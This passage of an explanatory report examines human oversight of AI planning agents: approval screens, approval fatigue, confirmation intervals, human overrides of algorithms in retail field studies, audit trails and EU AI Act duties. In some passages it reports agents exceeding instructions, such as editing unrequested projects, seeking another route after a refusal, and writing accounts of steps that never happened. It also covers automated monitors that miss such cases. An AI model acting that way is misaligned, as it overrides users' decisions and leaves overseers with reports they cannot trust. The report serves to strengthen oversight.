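The screen should take the quantities from the orders, not from the agent's description of them, and the approval should cover only those quantities. If the solver runs again overnight and B's order becomes 75 units, the planner needs to approve it again. The audit trail should also record which version of the plan the planner saw.

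In the experiment, the statement of the consequence omitted whether the action broke the user's restriction, because including this would have given the consequence screen a fact that the log screen lacked. A company has no reason to omit this information, so when a plan breaks the standing rule, a validator should block it or tell the planner about the violation.

Planners may also come to rely on the statement and stop looking at the evidence, which would be risky because the statement could be wrong or incomplete. The participants always saw correct statements, but in a separate test the monitoring program designed to supply those statements found 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice a wrong statement, which they haven't yet done. In the meantime, the screen should list anything the program couldn't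 check, such as whether customers would accept a late delivery.

One statement may not be enough when the problem developed over several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of this kind on both the log screen and the consequence screen. The missing 20 units also came from a chain of changes, so the last row of the table lists those changes in order to let the planner trace the shortage back to the limit of 10.

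### Two hundred approvals a day

Suppose a planner has to approve 200 actions a day and four of them (2%) are wrong. The table applies the experiment's results to that workload.

| | Short prompt | Consequence screen |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on approvals | 0.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Wrong actions approved, out of 4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Correct actions rejected, out of 196 | 16 | 28 |

With the consequence screen, approvers take nearly an hour longer and catch about 1.2 more wrong actions, or roughly 46 minutes of extra work for each one. They also hold up 11 or 12 more correct actions. That could be worthwhile for large orders but not for routine office supplies. The real times may be longer, because the calculation uses medians and a few difficult decisions could take several minutes each.

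The figures for wrong actions are probably too favourable, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. The planner would see about 49 correct actions for every wrong one, and would be reviewing them all day instead of for 20 minutes.

The planner's rejections would also usually be mistaken. In the experiment, 84% of the rejections on the consequence screen were right, because so many of the requests were unsafe. With four wrong actions among 200, the same screen would lead to about 31 rejections, of which only three would be right. A planner who found that nine out of ten of their objections were unfounded would probably object less often.

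The planner may also have less than 1.8 hours for approvals. In one hour, the planner can make about 108 careful decisions on the consequence screen. If the planner approves the rest without looking, about 2.4 of the four wrong actions get through, which is slightly worse than using the short prompt for everything. But if a program could sort the actions so that 90% of the errors were among the 108 the planner reviewed, only about 1.3 would get through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same general point, that a reviewer's attention is limited and sending them too many cases can make a system less safe.

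A program can also block some actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring program this way with two small language models. It reduced the number of runs with an unsafe action from 52 of 120 to 6 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The researchers suggest blocking clear violations and sending people the cases where the program lacks evidence.

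### When approval becomes a habit

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use ask people to approve actions as they arise. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is one of them. Users accepted 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later Anthropic announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

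If 98% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, between three and four of the planner's four wrong actions would get through on average.

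Anthropic published these results when it replaced most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but in an earlier test it had missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In the cases it missed, it had often recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

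Independent studies also suggest that people approve too readily. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or being able to. The way users reviewed requests was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the request (some reports involved both). Public reports mostly describe things that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval fails. But the results can be serious, as the damage was permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

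Some users describe this habit themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

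Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Suppose a planner has approved 30 small cuts to an order without much thought. An agent that learned from those approvals might stop asking about small cuts, even though the planner never decided to allow them without review. Wang and colleagues point out that the "always allow" button in many systems permanently widens what the agent may do.

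### From programmers to planners

The coding evidence applies best to planners who approve many small actions, such as daily replenishment orders. Someone who signs off one plan a week is unlikely to suffer the same fatigue. A purchase order may also be easier for a planner to judge than a long command is for a programmer, because the planner knows roughly how much each shop sells.

But planners and programmers both have to catch errors that produce no warning. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks didn't detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining confident, and some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem. A planner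 who sees the status "optimal" beside a plan for 80 units is in much the same position.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people whose work is closer to a planner's. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised an agent doing everyday tasks over a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action separately. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

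The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who used them blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through, so fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. Where possible, a planner's rule should settle the decision in advance, as "never plan fewer than 100 units" does, rather than postpone it like "ask me about large orders".

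### How many steps between confirmations

An agent that asks for confirmation after every step keeps interrupting the planner. If it asks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. A simple calculation gives a reasonable interval between confirmations.

Let *c* be the time a confirmation takes, *p* the chance of an error at each step and *r* the time needed to redo a step. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation every *k* steps.

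1. Each step's share of the confirmation time is *c*/*k*.
2. If an error occurs, the agent has to redo the faulty step and every step after it, up to the confirmation. If the error is equally likely at any of the *k* steps, that is (*k* + 1)/2 steps on average.
3. The expected time for rework is therefore about *pr*(*k* + 1)/2 per step, provided that errors are rare enough for two in the same interval to be unlikely.
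4. The total cost per step is *c*/*k* + *pr*(*k* + 1)/2. A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the derivative, −*c*/*k*² + *pr*/2, equals zero.

This gives

*k* = √(2*c*/(*pr*)).

If a confirmation takes 2 minutes, redoing a step takes 4 minutes and the error rate is 5%, then *k* = √(4/0.2) = √20, or about 4.5, so the agent should ask every four or five steps. Confirmations and rework then take about 1 minute per step, compared with 2.2 minutes if the agent asks after every step and 1.3 if it asks after every ten. For an unfamiliar kind of request with an error rate of 20%, the best interval falls to about two steps.

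The formula assumes that the planner catches every error at the next confirmation. If the planner misses a quarter of the errors each time, as approvers did with the consequence screen, some errors carry over into the next interval and cause more rework. Including this shortens the best interval from 4.5 steps to about 3.5.

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues developed a more detailed model that lets the error rate vary from step to step and includes the time people spend finding the mistake. They tested its schedule of checks with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time than when people confirmed only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The study didn't compare the schedule with confirmation after every step. The researchers also built mistakes into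 the agents' work, so the schedule would probably save less time with an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The formula works when the agent can correct a mistake by repeating some steps, as it can when editing a draft plan. It doesn't work when the agent orders custom parts that the supplier won't take back. If the agent places the wrong order at step 2 and asks for confirmation after step 4, the planner finds out too late to recover the money.

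Using a very large *r* doesn't solve the problem. With *r* = 100 minutes, the formula gives an interval of 0.9 steps, but even checking after every step would be too late because the confirmation has to come before the order.

For an action like this, asking the planner to confirm is worthwhile if *pdL* > *c*, where *p* is the error rate, *d* is the share of errors the planner catches, *L* is the loss from a wrong action, and *c* is the time the confirmation takes, with *L* and *c* both measured in the planner's time. With a 5% error rate and a planner who catches three quarters of the errors, a two-minute confirmation is worthwhile if the loss is more than about 53 minutes. If the planner has fallen into the habit of approving and catches only 5% of the errors, the loss would have to be more than 13 hours. In that case, improving the review or using a validator would be better than adding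 another prompt.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system for coding agents that separates changes people can undo from actions they can't. The agent works on a temporary version of the files, and the user reviews all the changes together before they become permanent. The system asks immediately only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. In another 11 tasks, which had hidden harmful side effects, the agents corrected the effects themselves in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review.

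A planning agent could work the same way. It would be free to change a copy of the model, run the solver and draft orders, but no order would leave the company until the planner released it.

### Approving a plan or approving each action

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found an error, but the difference still suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command.

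A plan also shows the combined effect of many actions. Suppose a retailer's agent cuts the orders for 200 products by 3% each. Every order looks reasonable, and a planner could approve all 200 without noticing that total stock will also fall by 3%. A plan could show that total on one line.

But approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well. Demand or prices may also change after the planner approves the plan, so an order approved in the morning may no longer be needed by the afternoon.

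A sensible combination would be to have the planner approve the plan and a program compare each order with it. Orders that match go out, and the planner sees only those that differ. Suppose the planner spends 15 minutes reviewing the plan, and 10 of the day's 200 orders differ from it. At 33 seconds each, those take less than six minutes, so the total is about 21 minutes instead of 1.8 hours. The planner could use some of the saved time to study the plan more closely. None of these studies tested this arrangement with operational plans, and it would work badly if conditions changed so often that most orders differed from the plan.

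The screen also needs to make clear what a rejection means. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, because an agent may look for another way to do what the user has just refused. If the planner rejects the order for 70 units from B, the agent might buy the same 70 units from another supplier, and customers would still be 20 units short. With separate buttons for "don't order from B" and "make a new plan that supplies all 100 units", the planner could tell the agent what to change.

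## What planners add when they override an algorithm: field studies in retail and warehousing

Retailers and warehouses have for years let staff adjust an algorithm's recommendations, for example by cutting an order from 70 units to 60 instead of rejecting it. Some have run field experiments to find out whether these changes help, and the results depend largely on whether the person had information that the algorithm lacked. Most of these algorithms involve no language model, but the results are still useful for deciding what an agent should ask a planner to do.

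### Keeping a part that the tool would remove

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of car replacement parts. The retailer's software recommended removing certain products from individual stores, and its merchants, who manage the product range, could keep them. The experiment covered about 4,400 products and 2,800 stores. For each product, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest, so the researchers could compare the same product both ways.

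The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered profits on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software had years of sales data for old parts but very little for new ones, while a merchant might know which cars were about to need a new part. The average loss is barely distinguishable from chance in several of the robustness checks, but the difference between new and old products is clear in all of them.

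### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain let 24 merchants intervene earlier, by changing a product's demand forecast before an inventory algorithm used it (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). For a comparison group of products, the algorithm used its own forecast. The experiment covered 17,476 products in total, and the merchants' adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

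Two thirds of the net gain from merchants' adjustments came from the top-earning tenth of products, and 97% came from the top fifth. In two of the four lowest-earning tenths, the adjustments clearly reduced profits. Merchants probably took more care over the products that mattered most. A company could get nearly all of the benefit by asking them about only the top-earning fifth of its range.

New products benefited most here too. Only 3% of the products were in their growth stage, but the merchants cut the average squared error of those forecasts by about 61%. The error barely changed for established products, even though merchants had adjusted about 80% of the forecasts, so much of that work did not improve accuracy. However, profits did rise on the established products with high margins.

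Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an adjustment improves a forecast. If *ε* is the algorithm's error and *η* is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the new error is

Var(*ε* + *η*) = Var(*ε*) + Var(*η*) + 2 Cov(*ε*, *η*).

The second term is the noise that the merchant adds. The third is negative if the merchant tends to move the forecast in the right direction, but the variance falls only if Cov(*ε*, *η*) is below −½ Var(*η*). A merchant with real information can therefore still make the forecast worse.

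Suppose an algorithm's forecast is always 10 units too high or 10 too low, equally often, and a merchant moves it by 10 each time. If the merchant chooses the right direction, the error disappears. If not, it doubles to 20. The average squared error was 100 without the merchant. With a merchant who is right 70% of the time, it is 0.3 × 400 = 120, and the merchant would have to be right more than 75% of the time to improve it. If the merchant moved the forecast by only 5, being right 62.5% of the time would be enough. (Squared error counts large misses heavily. For the average size of the error, the threshold in both cases is 50%.)

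### Habit, pressure and boxes that are too small

Evidence from other companies is mixed. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped, while upward ones were more likely to do harm. Earlier research at four supply-chain companies, cited in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found that small adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and larger ones to improve it. This doesn't contradict the calculation above, because people presumably make a large change when they have a definite reason, such as a cancelled promotion, and a small one when the number just looks a bit high.

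Some overrides have little to do with information. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, store managers repeatedly postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. The researchers attribute such behaviour to bias, although a manager with a full stockroom has a good reason to wait. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which draws on data from a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when there was little past data or the environment was very uncertain, but could make them worse when under pressure from stakeholders or given the wrong incentives. For instance, a manager whose boss complains about empty shelves but never about leftover stock will tend to raise the forecast regardless of the data.

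A person may also depart from a plan because it is hard to carry out. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied Alibaba warehouse workers who received instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to pack it. The workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. The researchers distinguish information deviations, where the worker has a better solution because of information the algorithm lacks, from complexity deviations, where the worker can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because the items fit only in one awkward arrangement. On average, the deviations increased packing time.

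Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. On the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The experiment shows that a company can use repeated overrides to revise its algorithm. It didn't test a ban on deviations, so it can't show how much the useful ones helped.

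We can learn little about rare disasters from these averages. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall pricing algorithms that listed a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01. Some small sellers lost up to £100,000. Even without knowing the best price, anyone could have seen that those prices were wrong. It is therefore worth letting people stop an algorithm's decision even where their adjustments usually lose money.

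### When a language model explains the recommendation

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written explanations help people judge an AI's recommendations. In a field experiment, 228 people made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. The rationales increased people's reliance on the AI instead of strengthening their judgement, and may have led them to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

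In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier version of the study, mouse-tracking data showed that people who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to reject an idea overrode them more often, especially when they were given a written rationale. An explanation may therefore help people who examine it but persuade those who don't. However, people who already had doubts may have looked more closely, and judging a new invention is a different task from checking a stock order.

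*AI Agents for Inventory Control* studied a task closer to a planner's work, although in a classroom. Its 69 participants managed stock in up to three games, each with a different arrangement. In one, they saw an algorithm's recommended order. In another, they saw a language model's revised recommendation and its reasoning. In the third, the language model placed orders without their approval, but they could give it written guidance every four periods. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

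| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Algorithm, then a person decides | 0.466 |
| Algorithm, then a language model decides | 0.482 |
| Algorithm, then a language model, then a person decides | 0.534 |
| Algorithm, then a language model, with human guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People improved on both the algorithm and the language model when they made the final decision. The increase from 0.466 to 0.534 doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the language model's recommendations were also better than the algorithm's.

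The researchers also asked whether individuals gained, or whether weak players copied the language model while strong ones ignored it. Nobody played the same game both with and without it, so the researchers compared the distributions of scores. As a benchmark, they took each unassisted player's score or the language model's own score, whichever was higher. If 70% of those benchmark scores are at or below some level, but only 40% of the assisted scores are, at least 30% of people must have beaten their benchmark with help. In the three games, this lower bound was 60%, 30% and 36%, with wide margins of error. The average individual gain was clear in only one.

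Designers can learn more from what the participants noticed. Participants changed orders after a sudden jump in demand, and they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as in transit and so recommended ordering too little. The language model didn't always detect the missing orders, and participants corrected for this by ordering more.

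### Correcting the answer and correcting the reading

These studies all measure how well people correct an algorithm's answers or forecasts, which is a different task from correcting an agent's reading of a request. Suppose the two-plant company's plan is 60 units from A and 40 from B, at a cost of 620. A planner who changes it to 55 and 45 because B "feels safer" is claiming to know something about B that the model leaves out. If the planner is wrong, the change adds 15 to the cost for no benefit.

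In the earlier example, the agent misread "Cut A to 50" and set A's limit to 10. The planner can correct this by remembering what they meant, which the solver has no information about, without having to predict demand or find a better plan than the solver. The merchants and packers in the field experiments had no agent interpreting their requests, so the experiments don't show that people are bad at correcting such misreadings. The 5.77% loss is therefore not a reason to remove the step in which the planner confirms the restated request. That step can still fail if the planner approves by habit, but the experiments don't measure that either.

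### Asking for facts before the solver runs

If people mainly help by supplying information, the agent should ask for it before the solver runs. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* takes this approach to inventory. It argues that much of what a model needs is in people's memories and informal language, so a language model should ask for it and leave the ordering policy to a method that engineers can verify. For example, it might ask what customers do when a product runs out. If they wait for the next delivery, the company has only delayed the sale, but if they buy elsewhere, it has lost the sale, and the best amount of stock may be quite different.

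Suppose plant A's planner knows that a crew training day limits A to 48 units this week. If the agent asks "Is anything reducing capacity at A or B this week?", the planner can give the new limit, and the solver then returns 48 units from A and 52 from B, at a cost of 656. If the planner instead sees the finished plan of 60 and 40 and takes 12 off A's figure, the company makes 88 units and is 12 short unless someone also raises B's figure. That's easy to remember with two plants, but a real plan might need hundreds of matching changes.

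The forecast experiment is encouraging evidence for this design, because merchants changed an input and the algorithm worked out the consequences. But it isn't a controlled comparison with the experiment on removing parts, because the merchants were also making a different decision. They still adjusted numbers rather than stating facts or constraints, and a vague feeling can influence a forecast as easily as an order.

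The classroom experiment suggests the opposite. Participants who gave the language model guidance every four periods scored 0.464, no better than the language model alone and well below the 0.534 of those who made the final decision. Moving people to an earlier stage and giving them less to do can therefore remove their contribution. But participants who gave guidance could intervene only a quarter as often, and the language model had to turn their general advice into orders. The experiment didn't test having the agent ask people specific questions before each order. For example, the algorithm didn't know which orders were lost. If the agent had asked whether each late order was still coming, the participant could have identified the lost ones, and the algorithm could have stopped counting them.

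None of these studies compared having planners answer questions before the solve, adjust the plan afterwards, or do both. A direct test would randomly assign planners to these three conditions. It would need to measure profit or unmet demand as well as forecast accuracy, because Kesavan and colleagues found that a better forecast doesn't necessarily increase profit.

### When the constraint appears only in the plan

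Planners often can't list every constraint in advance, because some rules are so familiar that nobody mentions them until a plan breaks one. In the consulting projects described earlier, one language model's questions were much more likely to lead to a fix once it had a complete plan than at the start. An agent that asked for facts beforehand and then refused any changes would miss these constraints.

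Running the solver again after the review would let the planner add constraints missing from the model. Suppose plant B makes the product in batches of 35, which the model doesn't include. The planner doesn't think to mention this, but notices the problem when the draft plan shows 40 units from B. Rounding 40 down to 35 would leave customers 5 units short, and rounding it up to 70 without changing A would make 30 units too many. If the planner instead explains the batch rule, the agent can add it and run the solver again. The best plan is now 30 units from A and 70 from B, at a cost of 710.

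The second result also shows the planner that the constraint costs 90, so it may be worth asking whether B could run a part batch. The same comparison helps to identify requests made out of habit. If the planner says only that B "should make at least 50", the new plan costs 650, and the agent can ask why the extra 30 is worth paying. There may be a good reason, such as a promise to B's staff. If not, the planner can keep the original plan.

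This wouldn't stop every bad override. A planner who wants a particular number can invent a constraint that produces it, and the agent can misread the planner's reason, so the new constraint needs the same confirmation as any other change to the model. The planner also has to review the new plan, because it may break another unstated rule. After two or three rounds, it would be sensible to involve someone who can examine the model.

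A second solve also takes time. If the plan takes all night to compute, the planner may have to adjust the order by hand in the morning, with a validator checking that the total still meets demand. A packing worker can't wait for a new calculation while parcels pile up. Both should be able to act and then choose a short reason, such as "box too small" or "order lost". If the same reason keeps coming up, the engineers can add it to the model, and the agent can ask about it before the next solve.

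## Audit trails and legal duties: the EU AI Act

Planners' and packers' reasons for an override are only useful later if the company can find them beside the plan that was overridden. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides and to use any patterns to update the model. An audit trail should also let someone who wasn't there see what the planner asked for, what the solver computed, who approved the plan and what the company then did. EU law will soon require part of this record for some planning agents.

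### The record of one cycle

The table shows a complete record for the week in which plant A lost a line and its limit fell from 60 units to 50. The times and version numbers are invented.

| Entry | What the record holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request as written | "Plant A has lost a line and is down to 50 for the rest of the month. Can we still cover every order?" Monday, 09:02 | Chat interface |
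| Agent's restatement | "A's limit is 50 until the end of the month. B's limit stays at 70, and all 100 units must ship." The planner accepted this at 09:03 | Chat interface |
| Data and versions | Copy of Monday's orders, optimisation model 212, name and version of the language model | Program that starts the run |
| Changed constraints | A's limit: 60 → 50, until the end of the month. No other changes | Program that compares the old and new models |
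| Solver settings | Solver version, 60-second time limit, tolerance of one part in ten thousand | Solver log |
| Status and gap | Optimal, no remaining gap | Solver log |
| Raw result | 50 from A, 50 from B, cost 650 | Solver output |
| Explanation | "Every order is covered, for 30 more than before" | Chat interface |
| Approver and screen | The planner's name, 09:12, and a saved copy of the screen: A 60 → 50, B 40 → 50, 100 units planned against 100 needed | Approval screen |
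| Action sent | Orders for 50 units from each plant, with order numbers | Ordering system |
| Outcome | 50 units arrived from A and 45 from B. The other five were on a lorry that broke down | Warehouse and haulier |

An auditor can check most handoffs by comparing two rows. If the restatement doesn't match the request, the agent misread the planner. If the explanation doesn't match the raw result, the agent misdescribed the solver's answer. If the orders don't match the approved quantities, the company placed orders nobody had approved.

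The auditor can also rerun the solver's part of the week by loading model 212 with Monday's data and the same settings, which should give a cost of 650 again. In other cases the quantities could differ, because several plans can tie for best and a newer version of the solver may return a different one. The language model is harder to rerun, since it can answer the same prompt differently and its provider may have withdrawn the version used. The record therefore has to include the agent's exact words.

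### Why the tools should write the entries

Suppose the agent writes itself the note "B can supply 45" after the short delivery and, as in the earlier example, lowers B's limit the following Monday.

An auditor who had only the agent's notes would find a consistent story, in which B delivered 45 units and its limit is therefore 45. The auditor would find the mistake from either the haulier's entry, which gives the real reason for the shortfall, or the list of changed constraints, which would show B's limit going from 70 to 45 without any request from the planner.

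An agent's account of its work is generated text, so it can omit a step or describe one that never happened. Such fabrications started about a quarter of the failures in the Villanova study of 95 runs. Tools can also produce misleading log entries, such as the repeated dose results in one SAGE run. Giving each calculation its own number and timestamp would make the repetition obvious.

The agent's notes are still worth keeping, because "B can supply 45" shows where the wrong limit came from. But the record should label them as the agent's text, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete earlier entries. Anyone who finds a mistake should add a correction and leave the original visible.

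### PROV-AGENT: linking the entries

Provenance is the history of a piece of data, including what it came from, which process produced it and who was responsible. The web standard W3C PROV describes this history as a network of data, activities and responsible parties, who may be people or software. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to language-model agents.

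Their system records each tool call, with its inputs and outputs, and links it to the language-model calls behind it. For each model call, it keeps the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which affects how much the answers vary. Engineers add a line to the tool's code and wrap the language model, and the software then records every run automatically, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's description of what it did.

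Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on software that mimics the control loop of a metal 3D printer. After each layer, sensor data goes to a physics model, which predicts the effects of different options for the next layers. A program scores the predictions, and GPT-4o chooses an option. Each choice affects the next, so an error can carry over from layer to layer, as B's limit of 45 carries over from week to week.

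The researchers show five kinds of query. A user can, for example, trace a decision back to the first sensor reading, retrieve the prompt behind a surprising choice, or follow a wrong value forward to everything it affected. For the two plants, an auditor could trace B's limit of 45 back to the agent's note, then list every later plan and order that used the limit.

This is a useful design, but the evidence for it is preliminary. The live connection between the real printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The paper shows that the queries are possible, but it doesn't measure how often people find the cause of an error or how long they take. The first version records only the agent's name and ID, although the design has room for the versions of its tools. A company would have to add the approval screen itself. Users can question the database in ordinary language through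 another agent, but that agent can also misread a question, so an auditor needs to see the query it ran.

### When nobody reads the log

A complete log doesn't help if nobody looks at it. In both the Villanova and SAGE runs, the log often contained evidence of the problem, but that evidence had no effect.

Auditors also need time to read the records. A company that plans weekly produces 52 records a year, which an auditor could read in under nine hours at ten minutes each. A system that plans every hour, like Azure's, produces 8,760 records, which would take 1,460 hours. The auditor could read a random sample instead. If 1% of the records contain an error, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one faulty record. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance, but reading it would take 50 hours, and the auditor would still have to recognise the error.

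An ordinary program can compare the rows of every record and pick out the records where a limit changed without a request or an order differed from the approved plan. The random sample is then mainly for errors that the program wasn't designed to find.

Some companies may be unable to find the right log. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says mid-sized companies mostly have rules on keeping records but often can't prove that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs of a particular AI system. A company could test this by asking someone from another department to reconstruct one week's plan from its logs.

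### What the Act requires

The EU AI Act came into force in 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several parts of the Act but left its articles on logging, human oversight and deployers unchanged.

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match.

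The article doesn't mention the request to a planning agent, the changed constraints or the approver. A lenient regulator might accept a log with only start times, errors and final plans, though it wouldn't show how B's limit became 45. A stricter regulator could argue that the traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", and that a planning log without the constraints doesn't meet that requirement.

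The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify them for the customer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example with a planning agent |
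|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Question a plan that gets cheaper after a plant loses capacity |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Check the units supplied even when the status is "optimal" |
| Interpret the output correctly | See the remaining gap and any unmet demand |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Keep last week's plan or cancel an order |
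| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Hold all unsent orders |

The words "in a safe state" matter for physical systems. If a stop button froze a grid agent after it had opened one line but before it had closed the replacement, customers would lose power. The stop procedure therefore has to complete the switch or reverse it.

The duty on automation bias is harder to enforce. A training slide might make overseers aware of the bias, but they may not catch more errors as a result. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. The planted-error test suggested earlier for approval screens would at least give a company a measurement to show a regulator.

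A company that uses a high-risk system is its deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. This duty would apply to a limit based on one late lorry.

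The deployer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months can be too short for planning. If the agent lowers a limit in January for a repair and nobody restores it, the company may not notice until demand peaks in the autumn, after the January record has been deleted.

A company that builds its own agent or turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system will usually be both the provider and the deployer. The Omnibus requires the chatbot's original provider to help with documentation and testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out such a change.

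### Which planning agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by the laws in Annex I and needs an independent assessment. The table applies these rules to the kinds of agent described so far.

| Agent | Probably high-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
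| Answers supply chain questions or plans stock | No, neither annex covers this | Not applicable |
| Lowers the cost of running a grid | Only if its failure would endanger people | 2 December 2027 |
| Clears grid overloads or controls water pressure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assigns shifts using records of each worker's behaviour | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Plans radiotherapy | Yes, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
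| Protects people from a dangerous machine | Yes, but mainly under machinery law | 2 August 2028 |

Grid and water agents are the hardest to classify. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. Under the Omnibus, a system used only for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation is not a safety component, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is.

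Suppose an agent chooses the cheapest output for the two power stations, and a separate program rejects any plan that couldn't survive the loss of a line. A mistake by the agent would then normally cost only money, so the agent is probably not high-risk. If its plan went straight to the generators, a mistake could cause a blackout, and the agent would probably be high-risk.

The Commission's draft guidelines appear narrow. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads them as covering only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists network optimisation and demand forecasting among the draft's examples of systems that aren't high-risk. The draft came out in May 2026, before the Omnibus changed the definition, so the final version may classify some of these systems differently.

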